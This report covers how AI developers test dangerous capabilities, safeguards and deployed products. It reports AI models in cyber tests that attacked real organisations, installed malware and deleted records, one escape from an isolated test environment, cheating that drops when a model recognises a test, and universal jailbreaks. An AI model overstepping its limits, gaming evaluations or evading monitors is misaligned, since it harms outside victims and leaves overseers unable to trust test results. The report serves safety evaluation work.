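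OpenAI took a precautionary approach with Astra. Without waiting for proof that Astra had Critical capabilities, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule them out based on internal tests and expert assessments.

### Measuring capability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report evaluations from both before and after mitigation. Few did so in early 2025. A pre-mitigation test estimates how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. A post-mitigation test measures how well the safeguards work against the attacks testers tried.

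| Dangerous capability | Refusal of dangerous requests | Paid access | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe, but improve refusals before the next model | The same |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions, secure weights and great care over fine-tuning | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Hold back until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

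The refusal result hardly affects the decision to release open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. Both results matter for paid access. "Safe" in this table refers only to large-scale harms, such as chemical weapons or major cyberattacks, so a model in the second row could still be unsuitable as a homework helper.

To illustrate the method, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were prominent in 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they measured capability with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. These questions seemed harmless enough that the finished models almost never refused them. For the refusal test, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

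| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is the most a developer should accept, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom row of the first table, and OpenAI should have strengthened its safeguards before any release. o1 had similar knowledge but refused much more often, so paid access might be acceptable. The other two models might be safe even with open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four could be released, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would be a reason to worry about its successors. The researchers chose these limits only as illustrations. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, adds a limit of 20% for answering dangerous requests and calls both numbers arbitrary.

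The small samples also make the results less certain. A model that answered five of the 39 dangerous requests would have a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval on the chemistry questions runs from 50% to just under 60%, so its upper end is barely below the lower capability limit. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than helping someone through months of laboratory work. The case studies show how to use the method, but no company should base a release on their results.

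One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If the model lacks the dangerous ability, its refusals are irrelevant to large-scale harm, and if the safeguards are reliable, that ability does no damage. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals on a harmless model gives the developer practice before a dangerous one arrives, and that knowing the underlying ability helps it plan for safeguards failing. Their reply seems stronger because both tests are uncertain. Testers may have missed an ability, or a new jailbreak may appear next month, and a second kind of evidence limits the damage if either happens.

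Critics also worry that making a helpful-only model creates something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend tight security and restricted access. They also concede that their proposal is aimed at misuse by people and barely addresses models that pursue harmful aims of their own.

### Two evaluations from late 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic was finding it difficult to decide whether its models crossed the CB-2 threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

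For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had teams that included experts use the model on demanding research tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare earths. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario.

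But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only loosely relevant. Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but fairly complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. Doing 15 days of work in 16 hours sounds like a meaningful acceleration of expert research, which is part of the CB-2 scenario. The decision therefore seems to rest mostly on the low feasibility scores, and readers don't know whether a score of 5 would have reversed it. Graders also estimated the 15 days, which is weaker evidence than timing comparable teams without the model.

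OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation of GPT-6 Astra had a clearer result. The company first said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It later concluded, based on automated tests and expert assessment, that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

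OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards at this level even when only its own staff use the model. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, and paused internal work that did not comply. A test held just before public release would have come too late to inform these safeguards, because employees were already using the model.

### Does the model help people in a laboratory?

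An uplift trial tests whether a person can turn the model's knowledge into results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, organised the trial. Its funders were Sentinel Bio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The Forum described its grant in *Latest from the FMF*. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it.

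The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without help from staff. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represented building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant was in.

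Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

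The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the respondents predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A small disadvantage therefore remains possible, and a tripling is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it less convincing than the comparison they had registered in advance.

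Part of the difficulty was getting good answers from the models. They gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. A novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

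The result was very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight benchmarks, and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But the models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices limited the models' performance. A more skilled user might get much more from the same model, so neither study sets an upper limit on the danger.

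The laboratory trial also left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. It used models from mid-2025, which were well behind those of late 2026. The 5.2% figure is a useful record of what novices could do then, and the 6.6% figure is a useful baseline for later trials, but neither is a reason to be less concerned about Mythos 5.2.

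### When tests saturate

A capability test can help rule out danger only while models fail it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one of its researchers helped run the laboratory trial. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A developer that runs such a test on its next model will get another high score, which can't show that the model is safe. Given the results of the laboratory trial, a high score also doesn't show that a novice could build anything with the model's help.

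Harder tests are one response, but they take time to create and models soon catch up. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test that Anthropic used for CB-2 before releasing Mythos 5.1 first appeared in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Developers can also rely more on expert judgement, as Anthropic did with its graders, though judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

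Trials with people are more informative but slow. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR regards skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since one of the main biology benchmarks cost more, at $2.9 million. It suggests running trials about twice a year, relying on cheaper benchmarks for the releases in between, and using the trials to check what the benchmark scores mean.

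That schedule works only if a developer can correct a mistake after release. If a trial in March shows that a model released in January was more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten the filters on its paid service. But it cannot recall an open-weight model, so it needs the evidence before releasing one. METR also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, because good filters take months to develop.

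### Preventing harm during the test

Testing without safeguards can itself hurt people. Many cybersecurity evaluations use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to obtain hidden information from a practice computer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models in such exercises had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in its fuller assessment that September. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left them connected.

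In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target after it could not abandon its task.

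Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later withdrew that interpretation. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned of anything this severe, and they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

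In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after writing that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so nobody knows how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems.

Anthropic believes that isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the four incidents. But isolation can fail against a capable model. According to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Some tests also need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

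Testers therefore need to state which systems the model may attack, and to watch it while it works. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but testers had switched such filters off to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic's new monitors, which can stop a model mid-task, also catch the behaviour reliably. A monitor that blocks only actions against outside systems need not lower a model's score on the exercise, so testers have little reason to leave it off. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

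Detecting an incident quickly also matters to its victims. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it, and the company did not find it until August. For seven months, the people whose systems the model had entered had no warning from the company responsible. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected, searched about 481 million records for similar cases, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run an unreleased model without cyber safeguards.

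## Testing the safeguards and the finished product

A model with a dangerous ability may still be safe to sell if its safeguards work, so developers also run tests with the safeguards switched on. Four safeguards can apply to a student's message to the homework helper: refusals the developer trained into the model, instructions in the system prompt, filters on messages and answers, and account monitoring.

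### What testers measure in each layer

Testers measure trained refusals by sending harmful and harmless requests through the paid interface without a system prompt. The developer does this before release, and anyone who buys access can repeat it later. A new model isn't always better than the last. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and red-teaming, and found that it gave safer answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer harmless requests and applied the limits for users under 18 more consistently.

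Testers measure the effect of instructions by running the same requests with and without them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 through the paid interface with no system prompt, and again on its own chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The model handled harmful requests better with the instructions, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. The homework company's prompt may not bring the same improvement, so the company has to run this comparison itself.

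Testers count the harmful messages a filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks, and they measure how long it takes to run. The filter's maker usually publishes the first figures, but only the company running the product can measure errors on its own users' messages. A developer also chooses which of the two errors to risk. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the filters cautious and expected them to block some harmless requests.

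Account monitoring, which OpenAI lists as "offline detection and threat disruption", works over days or weeks, often after the answers have gone out. It can also strengthen the model's refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Useful measures would be the share of abusive accounts the company finds, how long it takes to find them, and how many innocent users it penalises. Outsiders can hardly measure any of these, because they have no access to the accounts. The developer may not be able to either if all the homework company's students use the model through a single customer account.

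### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10% of them. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that 0.5% get through. The correct calculation is:

joint failure rate = share of requests the model complies with × share of *those requests* that the filter misses

The second number equals 10% only if the two failures are independent. The table shows 10,000 harmful requests for which they are not.

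| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model refuses | 8,800 | 700 | 9,500 |
| Model complies | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The model still complies with 5% of requests and the filter still misses 10%, but the filter misses 60% of the requests the model complies with. As a result, 3% get through, six times the 0.5% estimate from multiplying the two rates. The filter works best on requests the model would have refused anyway. A tester who knows only the 5% and the 10% can conclude only that between zero and 5% of requests get past both safeguards.

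Layers of protection tend to fail together because their failures have the same causes. Both the model and the filter may miss a teenager's description of self-harm in new slang, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Attackers make the problem worse by keeping only the wordings that get past every layer.

The remedy is to test the layers together, or to run the filter on the requests that got past the model. This takes many prompts. With 1,200 harmful prompts and a 5% compliance rate, the tester has only 60 cases to give the filter. If the filter misses 36 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 47% to 71%.

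### How safeguards hold up against experts

The UK's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, described two years of tests on more than 30 models. In every system whose safeguards it tested, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of harmful requests. But these jailbreaks are becoming harder to find in some areas. An expert needed about 40 times as long to get past one model's protections against biological misuse as those of a model released six months earlier. The strength of safeguards varied greatly with the developer, the type of harm and whether the weights were open.

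The institute published these results in December 2025, so they do not cover the latest models. They also measure only compliance, so the answers testers obtained may have been wrong or useless to a novice. Still, expert hours are a better measure than a violation rate for this kind of threat, because once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it, and the average failure rate on ordinary harmful prompts no longer matters much. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, which is encouraging to the extent that skilled people spent a long time looking for one.

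Government testers depend on developers for early access. OpenAI has described its continuing work with the UK institute, which tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. But in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. This was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

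### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose one in 1,000 messages to the homework helper is harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. If the homework helper receives a million messages a month, the filter blocks 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the 10,890 blocked messages are harmful.

The company could have a person check each flagged message before anything happens to the student. At half a minute each, that would take about 90 hours a month, which is a lot for a company of eight people. If the filter wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless messages, about 47% of blocks would be correct. That would help far more than catching the last 10% of harmful messages.

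Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a common test set for filters, are toxic, and 87% of the same filter's blocks would be correct on that set. The F1 score, the usual summary of a filter's accuracy, combines the share of blocks that are correct with the share of harmful messages caught. This filter's score would be 0.89 on ToxicChat and 0.15 on the homework helper's messages. A buyer should therefore ask for the two error rates and apply them to its own estimate of how often harmful messages occur.

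### Measurements of stand-alone guardrails

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, compared specialist filters on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets, including ToxicChat. Some filters caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, so the best choice depends on the product. NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters, was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it carried out the analysis independently. The test covered only individual user prompts, not models' answers. For filters that accept a customer's policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis used one broad policy it had written, so a company with its own rules for teenagers would have to test the filters with those rules.

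Other recent figures come from researchers testing their own filters, and those in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) are unusually good. On 607 new examples, its filter missed 6 of 369 violations (1.6%) and wrongly blocked 1 of 238 harmless messages (0.4%), with an average delay of about 22 milliseconds. A general model with no special training for the task missed 15% of violations and wrongly blocked 36% of harmless messages. But with one error in 238 harmless messages, the filter's true rate of wrongful blocks could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 2.3%. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, anywhere from 4% to 57% of the filter's blocks could be correct. The examples also came from the kind of material the researchers had designed the filter for.

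Filters that reason before deciding can be slow. The largest filter in *RealGuard* (2026) took 57 milliseconds per decision, while GuardReasoner, an earlier reasoning filter, took 792. The RealGuard filter was also slightly more accurate on users' requests. One version of the filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% of requests took at least 326. Artificial Analysis points out that checking the answer can cause a more noticeable delay than checking the request, because the product may have to hold back text until the filter has finished.

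For an agent, one false alarm can ruin a long task. If a filter checks ten steps per task and wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, it will interrupt almost 10% of harmless tasks, assuming independent errors. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how filters affect agents that act through a body, such as a robot. Without a filter, one agent completed 62% of its safe tasks. A filter called EMBGuard raised false alarms on 27% of tasks when it checked the agent's plans from text alone, and completion fell to 45%. Llama Guard, which checked at the earlier perception stage, raised false alarms on under 3% of tasks, and completion fell only to 59%. The slowest filter, RoboSafe, made the agent take about 20 times as long.

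### Long conversations, tools and memory

A model's results on single messages may not carry over to long conversations. Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on single messages but about as well over several turns. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 tended to give longer and more detailed answers than desirable when the aim was to reduce the harm of a risky activity. If the homework helper keeps notes on each student, an answer in March may depend on a message from January, and a tester who always starts with an empty memory will miss this.

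Tools add a similar problem, because a sequence of actions can be harmful even when each action is acceptable. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It also turned the incidents into new tests, and found that models that did better on these tests behaved more safely in real use. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's monitors and procedures as on the model, so outsiders who receive only the final model will miss them. It proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it is taking steps to become such an evaluator, but its argument is sound.

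### Teams of agents

A product may also use several copies of a model, each with its own job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Anthropic models to see whether a team behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. Each team had a project manager that divided the work and eight coders that each built one part and could not message one another.

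In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals and the agents had to choose between them.

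The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's average score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

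Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The coders stayed within their assignments, so teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a repair. This adjustment can't prove the cause, and it consistently explained the recommender results for only one model.

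The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the team and observed the result. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. This brought teams back to the single agent's range on the sepsis task, but left a gap of 8 points for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

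In ten further tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. The gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models. All these tasks involved a trade-off, so a low safety score usually means the team put more weight on the business goal. Nobody has shown that the same gaps appear in products such as a tutor that works with an essay-marking agent, but a company building such a tutor should test the two agents together.

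### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

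A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one task that offered a chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

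The effect can also go the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. This may explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed part of the test's purpose.

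A pass is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 0.5% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 3% of all others. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 1% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3%), but the rate in real use will be close to 3%.

Developers check in several ways whether a model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. They can read its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. With access to the model's internal workings, they can also look there for a distinction between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found this distinction in all six models it examined. Developers can then suppress it and see whether behaviour changes. An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one internal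 signal of this kind moderately increased misaligned behaviour, so the model's ordinary test results had been somewhat too favourable. Outside testers often lack this access. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also make the test almost identical to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed such use, after removing identifying details. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it labelled nearly all the items in some traditional tests that way.

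OpenAI can also check the method's predictions after release. Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For agents, a second model simulates the tools' responses so the replay doesn't send real emails or delete real files.

Replays cannot replace red-teaming. OpenAI does not expect them to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages, and they generate only one new answer per conversation. They also require conversations like those the product will receive. Outsiders can use WildChat, the public collection of chatbot exchanges, but OpenAI's predictions from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with its own recent data. Before launch, the homework company has no conversations with its own students to replay,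 and the developer's records come from a different product with different users.

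## What the tests still show when another company deploys the model

The developer's system card describes a model with the developer's instructions and filters, or with none. The homework helper has a tutor's system prompt, another company's filter and users aged thirteen to seventeen. Some of the developer's results still apply to it, though evidence that a model can do something generally carries over better than evidence that it can't or won't. If testers got the model to explain a dangerous procedure, a new system prompt doesn't remove that ability. But if the model refused, new instructions may change its answer, and if it couldn't help, a new tool or further training may enable it to.

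In comments on draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, two US nonprofits, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, gave two reasons why developers' risk assessments often fail to predict the risks of finished products. First, a test may measure something that hardly matters in the product. For example, a tendency to agree with users might be a reasonable sign that a chatbot could manipulate people, but it means little in an app that sets reminders. Second, deployers adapt models in ways that get around the developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally.

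Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* sets out a scale of these adaptations from light to heavy. At the light end, a company only writes prompts or changes a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A company can also have the model answer from the company's documents. At the heavy end, the company trains the model further or trains a smaller model to imitate it.

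### Five changes to the homework helper

| Change | What still holds from the developer's tests | What needs a new test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor's system prompt | Dangerous knowledge that testers found | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | The homework company |
| A different filter, or none | Failure rates measured with filters off | The model and the new filter together | The homework company |
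| Fine-tuning on marked essays | Probably most of the knowledge, but little about refusals | Refusals for every kind of harm | The homework company, and the developer if it hosts the new version |
| Web search and email | Results for conversation without tools | Tool calls, and abilities that the tools add | The homework company for its own tools, the developer for dangerous capabilities |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Failure rates for each hazard, if the prompts resemble students' messages | Teenagers' wording, and how often each hazard comes up | The homework company, partly through a supervised pilot |

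Even a harmless instruction can weaken refusals. CDT and Data & Society warn that asking a model to reason step by step and giving it worked examples can both make safeguards less effective, and they cite 2023 research on step-by-step reasoning. A tutor's prompt may well use both techniques. Current models may behave differently, but it would take little effort to check by sending them a few hundred harmful requests with and without the prompt.

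Changing the filter can make a larger difference. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the developer's filter catches 90% of those, so the developer accurately reports that 0.5% got through. If the homework company's access doesn't include that filter, and the filter it bought misses 60%, as in the earlier example, 3% get through in the company's product.

A company that runs open weights may start with no filter at all. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners. It notes that most closed models offered through a paid interface have some built-in protection, such as filters on requests and answers, while deployers of open models have to choose among tools that duplicate one another and often don't work together. But running its own copy protects a company from unexpected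 updates. On a paid interface, the developer can update the model and make the homework company's tests out of date, even if the company changed nothing.

Tools can introduce harm that has little to do with the model. Hacker and Holweg describe a factory assistant that retrieves an outdated maintenance document and puts workers in danger. A homework helper could similarly endanger students by retrieving an old chemistry worksheet. The developer could not have found this fault because its test didn't include the worksheet. Partnership on AI cites connecting a model to live databases as an example of an update significant enough to warrant a new review.

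Only the homework company can easily test the whole product before launch, because neither the developer nor the filter's maker has the app. But the company can't test a version of the model without refusals, and its eight employees may not include anyone who has worked with suicidal teenagers. CDT and Data & Society recommend that red teams include specialists in the harm they are testing for, and that they test with the filter and tools the finished product will have. The homework company could give an outside specialist a test account, which would cost much less than hiring one.

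### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Suppose the company later pays to fine-tune the model on 5,000 marked essays, none of them harmful. According to studies from 2023 and 2024 that CDT and Data & Society cite, even apparently harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers had begun developing safeguards that withstand further training, but it was not yet clear how widely these would work.

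The developer's refusal rate is now useful mainly as a baseline. The best test is to send the same harmful prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model, then count the prompts on which the result changed. Suppose the original fails on 5 of 1,000 prompts and the new version fails on 20, including 17 that the original passed. The new version also passes two that the original failed, so 19 results changed. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would be about 0.07%. The company can therefore be confident that the essays weakened the refusals. The test works even if the prompts don't represent students' messages very well, because both models receive the same ones, but it can't measure how often the new version will harm a student.

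Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar division of work. The developer tests the original model with standard benchmarks in a general setting, and the company that customises it tests the result in the setting where people will use it. They also advise keeping a copy of the original, so that investigators can repeat a harmful exchange on it and check whether the problem existed before customisation. If the original behaves well under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to blame the customiser or the way it used the model, except in cases such as a developer failing to warn about a known limitation.

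That inference needs more care than they give it. A model that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time will still pass 20 repeats in a row more than half the time (0.97²⁰ is about 54%). And if harmless essays removed a refusal, both companies contributed to the failure, because one supplied the essays and the other sold a fine-tuning service with safeguards that couldn't withstand them. (Whether fine-tuning makes the homework company a provider in law is a separate question.)

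### Testing open weights before release

A developer that releases weights has to consider every version that other people might make from them. The expanded edition of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covers adapters, hosting sites and app makers. It suggests that open models should meet a higher standard of evaluation than closed ones, because the developer can do less after release. One test it describes is to fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible and measure the result.

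OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. To estimate the most harm someone could do with the weights, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the company's High threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

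OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had not reached High, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it with its own advanced training methods. This is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because a downloader can train refusals away but would probably struggle to train the model better than OpenAI could. The evidence may weaken as training methods improve, because the weights remain available. The study also covered only large-scale harms, which are not a tutor's main risk.

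A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising during training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

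It then measured the effect on its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
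| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

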